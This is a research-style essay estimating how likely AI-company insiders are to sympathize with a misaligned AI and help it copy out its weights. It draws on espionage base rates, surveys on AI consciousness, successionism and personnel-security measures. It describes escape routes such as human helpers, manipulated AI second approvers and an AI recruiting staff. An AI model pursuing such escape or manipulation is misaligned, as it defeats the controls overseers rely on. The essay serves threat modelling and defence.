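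Repeated checks could also catch people who come to sympathize with an AI only after joining. The US armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program uses such checks on people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and medical staff keep assessing them after the initial screening, and commanders can remove anyone whose health, drinking or conduct raises doubts. The armed forces still require two people to be present for many tasks with the weapons. They do not trust screening alone to find everyone who might be dangerous. An AI company has even less reason to trust it, since nobody has yet been able to test a screening method on known helpers of an AI.

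The experts behind the 2026 agenda seem to have had modest hopes for vetting. They ranked it tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of the ten most important measures. Those ten included confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which would both protect the weights even from some people who had passed every check. Delaney and colleagues warn that even the best personnel security in the world could not eliminate the risk from insiders. They are mainly concerned with foreign agents, but someone with sincere private beliefs could be just as hard to spot.

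A company can also measure how well its staff follow its existing rules. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting how often staff break security procedures, whether or not they mean harm, and how many people the company has flagged as possible risks. The number of flags is hard to interpret on its own, because a low count could mean that staff are loyal or that the monitoring team misses things. Frequent violations are easier to interpret, because a helper who shares passwords will not stand out if half the staff routinely do the same.

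### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic has been unusually specific about the limits of its protection. Its ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to models above a certain threshold of danger, covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders among its own employees. An update in May 2025 excluded "sophisticated" insiders. That label depends on access rather than skill, so even an unskilled technician with standing access counts as sophisticated.

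The standard therefore leaves out the people this claim is about. The position had not changed by February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic may still have some defences against them. Karnofsky argued in the exchange with Habryka that a company has its own reasons to keep this group small and vetted, so a formal promise would add relatively little. He also said that, with models as capable as those of the time, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups of them. Both points are fair, but a helper who wants to free an AI could be one of the vetted people, and the AI might be much more capable than a model from 2025.

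OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says that safeguards must be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", as well as to misaligned models. This describes what safeguards should do, not what OpenAI's can already do, although it sounds stronger than Anthropic's position. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework discusses protection for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, a danger that is closely related to a disloyal employee but different. Anthropic's admission is therefore poor evidence that its security is worse than its competitors', since Anthropic may only have been more willing to write the problem down.

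European rules could eventually give regulators a better idea of how many people would have to cooperate to remove a model's weights. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out, and to describe their security measures to the European AI Office. Regulators could use those descriptions to ask for that number, which would be more informative than the total number of staff with access.

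### Founders, executives and other exceptions

A strict approval rule constrains only the people who have to follow it. Suppose fifty people can reach the weights, and two of them must cooperate to copy them. Three others, perhaps a founder and two senior security staff, can each override the rule alone. As the chance that any one person would help the AI gets smaller, the chance that two of the fifty conspire successfully falls much faster than the chance that one of the three helps.

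| Chance that each person helps (p) | At least two helpers among the fifty | At least one helper among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

If sympathizers are fairly common, the fifty people bound by the two-person rule are the bigger danger. If sympathizers are rare, most of the danger comes from the three people exempt from the rule, even though they make up less than 6% of those with access. A company that is convinced almost nobody would help an AI should therefore give more attention to exemptions, because the rule already removes most of the remaining risk from everyone else.

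Founders are difficult to bring under such a rule because they may have power over the people who enforce it. At Anthropic, a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the founders decide together how to use it, according to thezvi. The share doesn't give any one founder the ability to copy a model, but it could make it awkward for a junior security engineer to refuse a founder who asks for an exception. RAND's level 4 is meant to address this by giving the security team authority to put security ahead of other people's wishes. Most companies could probably adopt that measure well before the rest of level 4, since it requires no new hardware.

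Senior security staff are harder to restrict because somebody has to be able to repair the access system when it fails. A company that locked everyone out could lose control of its own machines in an emergency. But it can divide the emergency powers among several people, alert others whenever someone uses them, and have a separate team keep the records. These measures are meant to ensure that even the most trusted person needs a colleague's help or is at least noticed quickly.

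AI systems may also weaken the two-person rule by serving as the second approver. Companies increasingly use AI models to review code and watch for suspicious behaviour, and Delaney and colleagues recommend assessing whether those models are trustworthy enough to do this. If the second approver is a copy of the misaligned AI, or a model that the misaligned AI can manipulate, it will approve whatever the misaligned AI's human helper asks for. One human helper would then be enough, even though the rule would still appear to require two approvals.

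## How many people in AI and technical work sympathize

Even a company that knew exactly who could copy its weights would not know how many of those people sympathize with AI. The evidence comes almost entirely from wider groups, such as AI researchers in general or American adults, and much of it is anecdotal.

People could come to sympathize with an AI because they think machines should succeed humanity, because they believe the AI is conscious and its developer is mistreating it, or because they have grown fond of it. These people would want different things. Someone who hopes a superior species will inherit the universe may not care about a chatbot that someone else can't bear to lose. Counting everyone who sympathizes for any of these reasons would therefore overestimate how many people would side with a particular misaligned AI.

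### Successionism

Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who coined the word "successionism", applied it to people who expect AI to lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accept that outcome. He describes several ways people come to this view. Some are so angry about what humans have done to the environment and other species that they may want to punish humanity. Others see AI systems as humanity's children and think it natural for children to take over from their parents.

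Richard Sutton compares AIs to children to argue against controlling them. Landymore reports that Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and said that much of the discussion about AI assumes we want one. In the extract on Slashdot, the interviewer asks whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, and Sutton begins his answer by saying that he sees nothing sacred about human DNA. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the scarce resources that keep humans alive might do more good supporting artificial creatures with better lives, in which case we should "engineer our extinction" (quoted in Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

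These arguments would lead people to want different things. Sutton's is mainly an argument against off switches and other controls. Shiller's supports only replacements that really would have better lives, so it gives no reason to release a system that might feel nothing. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants to build a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it control the government instead of humanity. Anyone who thought a particular AI already met this definition would be a full sympathizer, because they would want human control to end.

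In 2024, after talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. The two figures that AI Frontiers attributes to Critch, 5% and 10%, would put the total between 10% and 15%, depending on how many people accept both grounds.

The main weaknesses of this estimate are that Critch's colleagues weren't chosen at random and that Critch had to judge which of them were serious. Critch has worked on the dangers of AI for more than a decade, so people who disagree about humanity's value might seek Critch out for an argument, or might avoid the subject out of politeness. A person who says over drinks that humans don't deserve to survive may be in a bad mood or may enjoy shocking people. The number of conversations is a smaller problem. If Critch had spoken to a random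 sample of 300 developers and 15 of them had held the view, the true share would probably be between 3% and 8%.

People can easily start repeating guesses like this as statistics. Tech Issues Today describes a Reddit discussion in which people claimed that one in ten AI researchers would accept the end of humanity if a better AI took its place. They may well have got the number from Critch, directly or indirectly, so their claim shouldn't count as a second estimate.

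The discussion was about Michael Druggan, an engineer whom Elon Musk's xAI dismissed in 2025 over social media posts. Druggan had written that humans could pass the torch to a more intelligent species. When somebody replied that they would prefer their child to live, he called this selfish. He later defended his view, saying that moral significance depends on intelligence and emotion, not DNA, and that superintelligence is worth the risk even if it threatens humanity. He also said that in his ideal future humans would coexist with AI.

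Druggan's case is better evidence than a remark at a party because he stated the view publicly, under his own name, while working for a leading developer. But it concerns only one person, and nothing he wrote was an offer to help an AI escape. Colleagues who share his view have seen what can happen to people who post about it and will probably keep quiet, which makes them harder for their employer to find and for researchers to count.

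Musk's own position is unclear. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many people took the post to mean that AI should replace our species. One ambiguous sentence is weak evidence of anybody's beliefs. But a founder's opinion matters more here than a typical employee's, because a founder may be able to override rules that bind everyone else.

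### The Worthy Successor symposium

In June 2025, Faggella hosted a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion for people interested in these ideas. About 100 people attended, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Faggella said they included researchers from all the top Western labs. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended another of these events in September.

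The guest lists show that the idea interests some people at the companies that matter most, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage sympathize. People who like an idea are more likely to accept an invitation to discuss it, and some guests come to disagree. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with one of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, who told an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Even if all 100 guests at the June event had been convinced successionists from Anthropic and OpenAI, they would have been only about 1% of the two companies' staff in 2026.

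Jaron Lanier thinks successionists are few but influential. In an interview that Torres (2025) quotes, he said that some people working in AI don't want a "bio baby" because it might make them feel attached to the biological world. Giving up children for an idea is much harder than talking about it, so this would be unusually strong evidence of sincerity if it were true. But Lanier's account is second-hand, and people often have several reasons for not having children.

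Torres concludes from such examples that the wish to replace our species is closer to Silicon Valley's mainstream than to its fringe. Much of the apparent disagreement with Lanier comes from whom each counts. Torres includes people who hope to upload their minds to computers or change their bodies beyond recognition. These people may want *Homo sapiens* to disappear eventually, but they expect to be among its successors.

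### Which AI a successionist would accept

Most successionists attach conditions to the AI they would welcome. The conditions Alexander discusses in his essay include consciousness, separate individuals and curiosity about more than a single goal. He compares two futures. In one, AIs live alongside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy and continue to make art and argue about philosophy. In the other, an AI without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept something like the first but regards the second as a catastrophe, and he hopes that people like Page have thought about the difference.

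Alexander imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, far more advanced than we are, coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He concludes that he would be most willing to accept an AI successor if it didn't want to replace us by force. An AI that needed secret help to escape its developers would have trouble meeting that condition.

Counting everyone who accepts replacement in principle can be misleading, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's case shows. Torres (2025) quotes him as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get godlike superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. A survey might well count him as a successionist. Yet he is one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence, because he expects the AI we would actually get to be nothing like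 that.

People who want to become posthuman themselves have an even stronger reason to oppose a misaligned AI. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over reject AI successionism. They want the posthumans to be transformed humans, and they hope that an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines. A superintelligence that ignored their wishes might never let them merge.

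Some people seem to set very few conditions. A website promoting effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, declared that its supporters had "no affinity for biological humans". Others might set strict conditions but misjudge whether an AI meets them. An AI seeking help could claim to be conscious, curious and peaceful, and someone who had waited years for a worthy successor might readily believe it. Still, it seems reasonable to guess that only a minority of those in Critch's 1% to 10% would side with any given misaligned system.

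### Belief that AI systems are conscious and wronged

People who think an AI is conscious might want its developer to stop deleting it or retraining it against its will, without wanting it to rule anybody. They can pursue these aims openly, and at least one leading AI company has begun to look into the welfare of its models, which gives worried employees somewhere to take their concerns. The danger comes from people who think the AI is a prisoner whose freedom matters more than human control.

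For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The AI researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. The questions were about "subjective experience", defined in the survey as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

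| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that some AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability that some AI will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability that some AI will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Agree that AIs with it should have computing rights | 35% | 49% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build such AIs | 17% | 41% |
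| Agree that such AIs are more dangerous to humanity than others | 46% | 59% |

The researchers disagreed widely. Their median answer was 1%, but their average was about 12%. Since half of them said 1% or less, the other half must have averaged about 23% to 24%. A company where fifty people can access the weights might therefore have several among them who take the idea of a conscious AI seriously, even if the typical employee dismisses it.

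The survey also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they would give it some moral consideration. The median answer among researchers was 65%. The typical researcher was far below that level of confidence in 2024 and did not expect to reach it by 2034, but the forecast for 2100 was just above it. The belief that AIs are being mistreated may therefore become a more common motive over time.

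Both groups in this survey gave the least support to autonomy, political rights and computing rights. Computing rights included access to energy, maintenance and self-development, which is uncomfortably close to what an escaped AI would need. But respondents were imagining an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, and they were divided over whether to protect even such an AI's welfare for its own sake. Supporting a right is also very different from secretly giving an AI those things.

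Believing that an AI is conscious could even make someone more cautious about it. Nearly half of the researchers thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than other AIs, and a quarter disagreed. Someone who thinks an AI can suffer may also treat it better without wanting to free it.

The survey has two serious limits as a guide to the people with access. First, only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The email didn't reveal that the survey was about consciousness, so it can't have attracted people with strong views on that subject, but those who answered may still have been unusual in other ways. Second, the sample represents researchers in general, not the people who develop the most advanced systems, whom Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying. Those developers spend much more time with these models, which might make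 them more impressed by signs of a mind or more aware of how training produces those signs.

In its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, the Sentience Institute, an American research organization, asks people whether any existing AI is sentient, rather than asking for a probability. About one in five American adults said yes in 2023, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. This is compatible with the median of 5% that Dreksler and colleagues found, because half of the public can consider the idea very unlikely while a fifth accept it. Most AIMS respondents also wanted a ban on developing sentient AI, so the same person can both sympathize with AI systems and fear them.

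### Personal attachment

Someone attached to an AI system mainly wants to keep it. They might oppose its retirement or a change in its personality that makes it safer. Because they may care very little about its wider aims, they might help a system whose plans no successionist would endorse. Critch thinks romantic relationships with AI could lead some people to find their own death, or even everyone's, acceptable for the sake of an artificial partner, and he believes he has seen people turn against humanity in this way.

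The campaign to keep GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users loved, shows that attachment can make people protest. It is much harder to tell how common strong attachment is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that would be around a million people. At the same rate, a group of fifty employees would include an average of 0.075 such people, or fewer than one across ten groups.

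Employees could easily be more or less sympathetic to a model than ordinary users are. A researcher who tests a model all day sees it contradict itself and knows that a slightly different training run would have given it another character, which probably makes it harder to think of the model as a friend. But the researcher may also have spent more time with it than with any human colleague, and might feel responsible for it. A misaligned AI would also have more reason to charm people with access than to charm users at home, who have nothing it needs.

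### Asking people whether they would side with an AI

Dreksler and colleagues report no question about helping an AI against its developers. The Haskins Emerging Issues Center came closer when it asked 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about giving power to AI, though it did not survey technical workers specifically. According to Beliefnet, 41% supported letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49% strongly opposed it. Support was 55% among conservatives. The survey also found that 35% would let an AI control the world's largest militaries.

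Most of the people counted in these numbers are probably not sympathizers as defined here. Respondents to the military question were told that the AI's purpose would be to reduce deaths in war, so they were presumably imagining a system that did what people wanted. Many may have been comparing the AI with politicians they dislike. The results suggest that a large minority of young people don't object to AI government on principle. An AI that claimed to govern well could then win them over more easily, but that doesn't mean they want a misaligned AI to succeed.

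Asking employees directly about their sympathies would miss anyone who lied. It could also count people who weren't serious, because a few people in any survey tick absurd answers for fun or by mistake. If 2% of staff said they would free a dangerous AI, possibly none of them meant it.

Researchers can ask about embarrassing opinions with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. They give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two averages is the estimated share who agree with the sensitive statement. This method is far too imprecise for rare opinions. If people's totals typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error would be about five percentage points even if all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees took part.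 A survey of that size could detect a sympathetic majority but could not distinguish 0.1% from 3%.

### Alarm inside the companies

The AI employees who attracted the most attention in 2026 were those who feared AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

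Others who kept their jobs have been as blunt. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years, according to Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Around 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed a statement asking the US government to help them control the pace of AI progress.

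All this is good evidence that most people who think hard about AI takeover at these companies don't want it, and it should lower any estimate of the average chance that someone there sympathizes. It is much weaker evidence about whether a few exceptions exist. Suppose each of fifty people with access has a 2% chance of being a sympathizer, so the chance of at least one is 64%. If forty of them sign a petition for a slowdown, and we assume that nobody who signs is a sympathizer, the average chance drops to 0.4% and the chance of at least one sympathizer drops to 18%. At a company with a thousand such people, of whom 800 sign, the average also drops to 0.4%, but there is still a 98% chance of at least one sympathizer among the 200 who didn't sign.

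Signing a petition doesn't rule out sympathy either. A successionist who thinks today's methods would produce an AI like the one in the paperclip story has good reason to want more time, as does someone who believes companies are carelessly creating conscious beings. Both are unlikely to help a reckless takeover, but they might change their minds about a system that seemed to meet their standards.

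If one of fifty people with access is a sympathizer and ten alarmed colleagues resign, the company still has the sympathizer but has lost ten of the people most likely to notice and object. Their replacements may also be less worried, since someone who thinks the company is risking everyone's life is unlikely to apply for a job there.

Other employees seem resigned to AI rule without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large lab who expected a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. After only three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo already found this way of thinking common. The man is not a sympathizer, but he might still do little to stop AI rule, because people who think it is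 inevitable have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

### A rough range

If one in ten of the people in Critch's range would support a misaligned AI whose qualities they couldn't verify, 0.1% to 1% of AI developers would be sympathizers because of successionism. If as many again sympathized because they believed AIs are wronged or felt personally attached to them, the total would be 0.2% to 2%. The one in ten and the doubling are both guesses, so the true figure could easily lie outside this range.

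| People with access | Average number of sympathizers | At least one sympathizer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 to 1 | 10% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 2 to 20 | 86% to nearly 100% |

Engineers at power stations and biologists who handle dangerous pathogens have presumably spent less time around successionists, so a smaller share of them may sympathize. But the public is somewhat more likely than AI researchers to think that today's systems are conscious, which could raise that share.

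Sympathizers are also unlikely to be spread evenly across AI companies, because people pick up successionist ideas from friends, at parties and at events like Faggella's. The table doesn't account for this clustering, so it probably overstates the chance that a company, especially a small one, has any sympathizers.

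## How often sympathy turns into help, and how often it is caught

If 0.2% to 2% of AI developers would sympathize with a misaligned AI, the danger still depends on how many of them would help it. Most people with extreme political or religious opinions never act on them. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) therefore treat opinion and action as two separate pyramids. People climb the opinion pyramid as their ideas become more extreme, and the action pyramid as they move from doing nothing to legal activism and then to political violence.

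START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes the observation behind the model, that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. About 1% would then be a reasonable first guess for the share of sympathizers who become helpers, but this is only a rule of thumb and depends heavily on whom we count as radical. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) apply the model to a baseless conspiracy theory that millions of Americans believed. Some believers joined the crowd that broke into the US Capitol in January 2021, but the threat of radical action from the rest was relatively small. To use invented numbers, if 5 million people believed the theory and 1,000 of them committed a crime for it, the share who acted would be 0.02%. Among a few dozen people who had organized their lives around the theory, the share could be far above 1%.

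Someone who could never commit violence might still be able to copy a file, so the share of AI sympathizers who act could be higher than the share of political radicals who do.

McCauley and Moskalenko also observe that many people join in radical action before they hold radical ideas. Some have a personal grievance, or love somebody in the group, and adopt its ideas later. Similarly, an employee who was furious with the company, or devoted to one of its models, might do the AI a small favour first and come to share its aims afterwards, so an earlier survey of opinions would have missed them.

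Public opinion could affect how many sympathizers act, even though the public has no access. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to what people believe the masses think, because this can encourage or discourage political violence. An engineer would presumably find it easier to steal an AI's weights if they expected millions of people to see the theft as a rescue.

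### A base rate from espionage

Americans who spied on their own government are a useful comparison for a misaligned AI's human helpers. Most had authorized access to something valuable, and they knew that the other side's interests conflicted with their employer's, and they risked prison. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, covers 209 people who began spying in that period, including a few who defected, died or received immunity before a court could convict them.

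Money was the most common motive. The motive closest to sympathy for an AI is what Herbig calls divided loyalties, a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. It was the sole or main motive for about a quarter of the people overall, including 15 of the 68 who began before 1980, 13 of the 74 who began in the 1980s and 24 of the 67 who began later. That share probably overstates the role of belief, since some of these people were helping a country where they had family or had grown up.

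To turn these counts into a rate, we need the number of people who could have spied. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) gives about 4.2 million people with security clearances in 1983, 3.2 million in 1993 and nearly 4.3 million in 2010. The total passed 4.9 million in 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and had fallen back to 4.2 million by 2019. Four million is a fair round figure for the whole period, although the numbers before 1983 are uncertain. The period covers 69 calendar years, so the division for all motives is

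209 ÷ 69 ≈ 3.03 new spies a year

3.03 ÷ 4 million ≈ 0.76 per million people a year

For divided loyalties alone it is

52 ÷ 69 ≈ 0.75 new spies a year

0.75 ÷ 4 million ≈ 0.19 per million people a year

In other words, about one cleared person in 5 million began spying each year mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause.

Both numbers behind this rate are rough. Of the 209 spies, 62 held no clearance when they began spying. A third of those 62 relied on an accomplice who had access, and others passed on unclassified information. Leaving out all 62 would lower the overall rate by about 30%. The four million include many people who had little opportunity to spy. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) shows that only about 2.9 million of the 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information in 2019 had it.

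Between 1990 and 2015, people with top secret clearances began spying at only about twice the rate of clearance holders overall. Twenty-six of them did so, or one a year. About 1.4 million people held such clearances in 2010, which gives a rate of 0.7 per million a year. In the 1980s the rate had reached about 1.8 per million, mostly because more people, many of them young soldiers and sailors, tried to sell secrets for money.

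Some of these spies were sympathizers long before they had any access. A Cuban intelligence official recruited Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, an American couple disillusioned with their country's politics, and told Kendall to look for a government job that would give him access to secrets. Kendall eventually obtained a top secret clearance at the State Department, and the couple spied for Cuba for 30 years. Sympathizers who have no access yet can still be a risk, because a company that hires thousands of people a year could hire one who applied to gain access.

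### Correcting for spies whom nobody caught

Herbig says there are undoubtedly more cases that the authorities have not disclosed or discovered. The career of Robert Hanssen, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), shows how easily a spy can stay hidden. He first volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in November 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. For most of that time, his job was to counter Soviet intelligence.

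The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) concludes that Hanssen was not a master spy. He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the Soviet security service and put much of the cash it paid him into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's computer system for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. The system recorded these searches, but nobody looked at the record.

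The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test and reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. His wife caught him with a Soviet message in 1981, and he then stopped spying for four years. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported $5,000 in unexplained cash and other suspicious signs to a supervisor, who dismissed the report. The bureau then spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It began investigating Hanssen only in late 2000, when it received information that identified him, and arrested him two months before he had to retire.

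Hanssen is a poor example of sympathy, because he expressed strongly anti-Communist views. The Inspector General lists money, low self-esteem, a fascination with spying and the conviction that he could get away with it among his motives. A search for Communist sympathizers would have cleared him. AI companies that looked only for successionists could likewise miss people with other motives.

We can't estimate from his case how many spies were never caught, but it makes a large correction plausible. If the authorities found only one spy in ten, about 30 Americans a year began spying, and if they found only one in a hundred, about 300 did. The figure of 300 is hard to believe, because foreign intelligence services would have had to handle all of them, and defectors from those services would probably have exposed many more than they did. The table applies both corrections to the rate for divided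 loyalties.

| Rate used | New cases per million people a year | At least one among 50 people in ten years | At least one among 1,000 people in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known spies | 0.76 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Divided loyalties, known cases | 0.19 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Divided loyalties, one in ten found | 1.9 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Divided loyalties, one in a hundred found | 19 | 0.9% | 17% |

The FBI's history suggests a higher rate than the national average. The bureau had about 27,000 employees shortly after Hanssen's arrest. At least two agents, Hanssen and Earl Pitts, spied for Moscow during Hanssen's 25-year career. That is about 3 per million employees a year, four times the overall rate in the table. This sample is biased, though, because we chose the FBI because it had a famous spy.

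### From spies to helpers

The rates in the table cover everyone with a clearance, whether or not they sympathized with a foreign power. Nobody has measured how many cleared people put another country or cause first, so we can't calculate the share of sympathizers who acted without assuming a number. If 1% were sympathizers, the known cases imply that 0.02% of these sympathizers began spying over ten years, or 0.2% if the authorities found only one spy in ten. If only 0.1% were sympathizers, the shares would be 0.2% and 2%. McCauley and Moskalenko's figure of up to 1% falls within this range of 0.02% to 2%, but the range is so wide that this is weak support for their figure.

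In Herbig's data, the authorities stopped 54 of the 209 spies before they passed on anything. The other 155 passed on information at least once, and 56 of them kept spying for five years or more. The true success rate is presumably higher, because the data leave out spies who were never caught. Arresting a spy after the first success can still prevent years of further leaks, but an arrest does much less good once someone has stolen an AI's weights, because the AI may need only one complete copy.

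Spies also risk being caught when they contact the other side, a danger that an AI's helper might avoid. At least 58 of the 209 began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the FBI is well known to watch the embassies of likely buyers. Others offered their secrets to undercover FBI agents. An employee of an AI company can talk to the AI at work without arousing suspicion. The company may record the conversation, but someone with the right access might know which conversations it doesn't record.

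AI developers have also been vetted less than people with security clearances. Both differences suggest a higher rate than for spies. On the other hand, a foreign government can offer a spy money, experienced handlers and somewhere to flee. Eight of Herbig's spies defected before prosecutors could try them. A helper who had just released an AI would have nowhere obvious to go, at least until the AI controlled something.

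### Thefts at AI companies

Insiders have already stolen valuable secrets from AI companies, though apparently for ordinary reasons. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres that train large AI models, not model weights. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to build similar systems. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

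A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). His defence had argued that the documents weren't trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026).

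Ding's motive seems to have been commercial, and so does the one xAI alleged when it sued a former engineer in August 2025. The company claimed that he had copied confidential material about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Neither case involved loyalty to an AI, and no one is publicly known to have stolen from an AI company for an AI's sake.

This clean record offers limited reassurance because the companies are young. Suppose their employees have worked a total of 30,000 years without anyone stealing for an AI. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 people a year. That is about 500 times the known rate of spying from divided loyalties. At that rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one person in a group of a thousand would steal for an AI within ten years. Counting only employees who could have taken something important would raise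 the upper limit. The calculation also assumes that the companies would have noticed a theft and that the public would have heard about it.

### What people who took an AI's side have done

The best-known employee to take an AI's side is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's chatbot LaMDA before its release. In 2022 he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and told his managers, who rejected the idea. He then went public and published conversations in which LaMDA described its feelings. He also said that it had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to speak with it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July.

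Lemoine went further than most people with unusual opinions about AI, risking his job and losing it. He also seems to have acted partly on a request from the AI itself, which is what a misaligned AI would need from a helper. But he wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, not for it to escape or take power, and there is no sign that he tried to take its weights. He was not a sympathizer in the sense used here, because he didn't think LaMDA's aims conflicted with human control.

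The campaign to keep GPT-4o involved far more people, nearly all of them outside OpenAI. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month. Users again organized petitions and protests, and some asked OpenAI to publish the weights so that they could run the model themselves. OpenAI retired the model anyway, but there is no sign that anyone stole the weights after these lawful efforts failed.

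That outcome fits the claim that access matters more than numbers, but it is weak evidence of what an equally devoted employee with access would have done.

Protest and crime also seem to attract somewhat different people. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) surveyed students in the United States and Ukraine, and a representative panel of Americans, about their readiness for legal activism and for illegal or violent action. The two kinds of readiness were correlated but distinct, and the study found only mixed support for the popular idea that activism leads people into radicalism. A company that treated every employee who signed a petition for an AI as a future thief would therefore be wrong about nearly all of them.

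### Whether AI persuasion could raise the rate

Many spies might never have started if nobody had asked them. Of the 207 spies in Herbig's data whose beginnings are known, 87 were recruits rather than volunteers. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. A misaligned AI could recruit sympathizers as well as inspire them, and some of the people it spoke to every day would have the access it needed.

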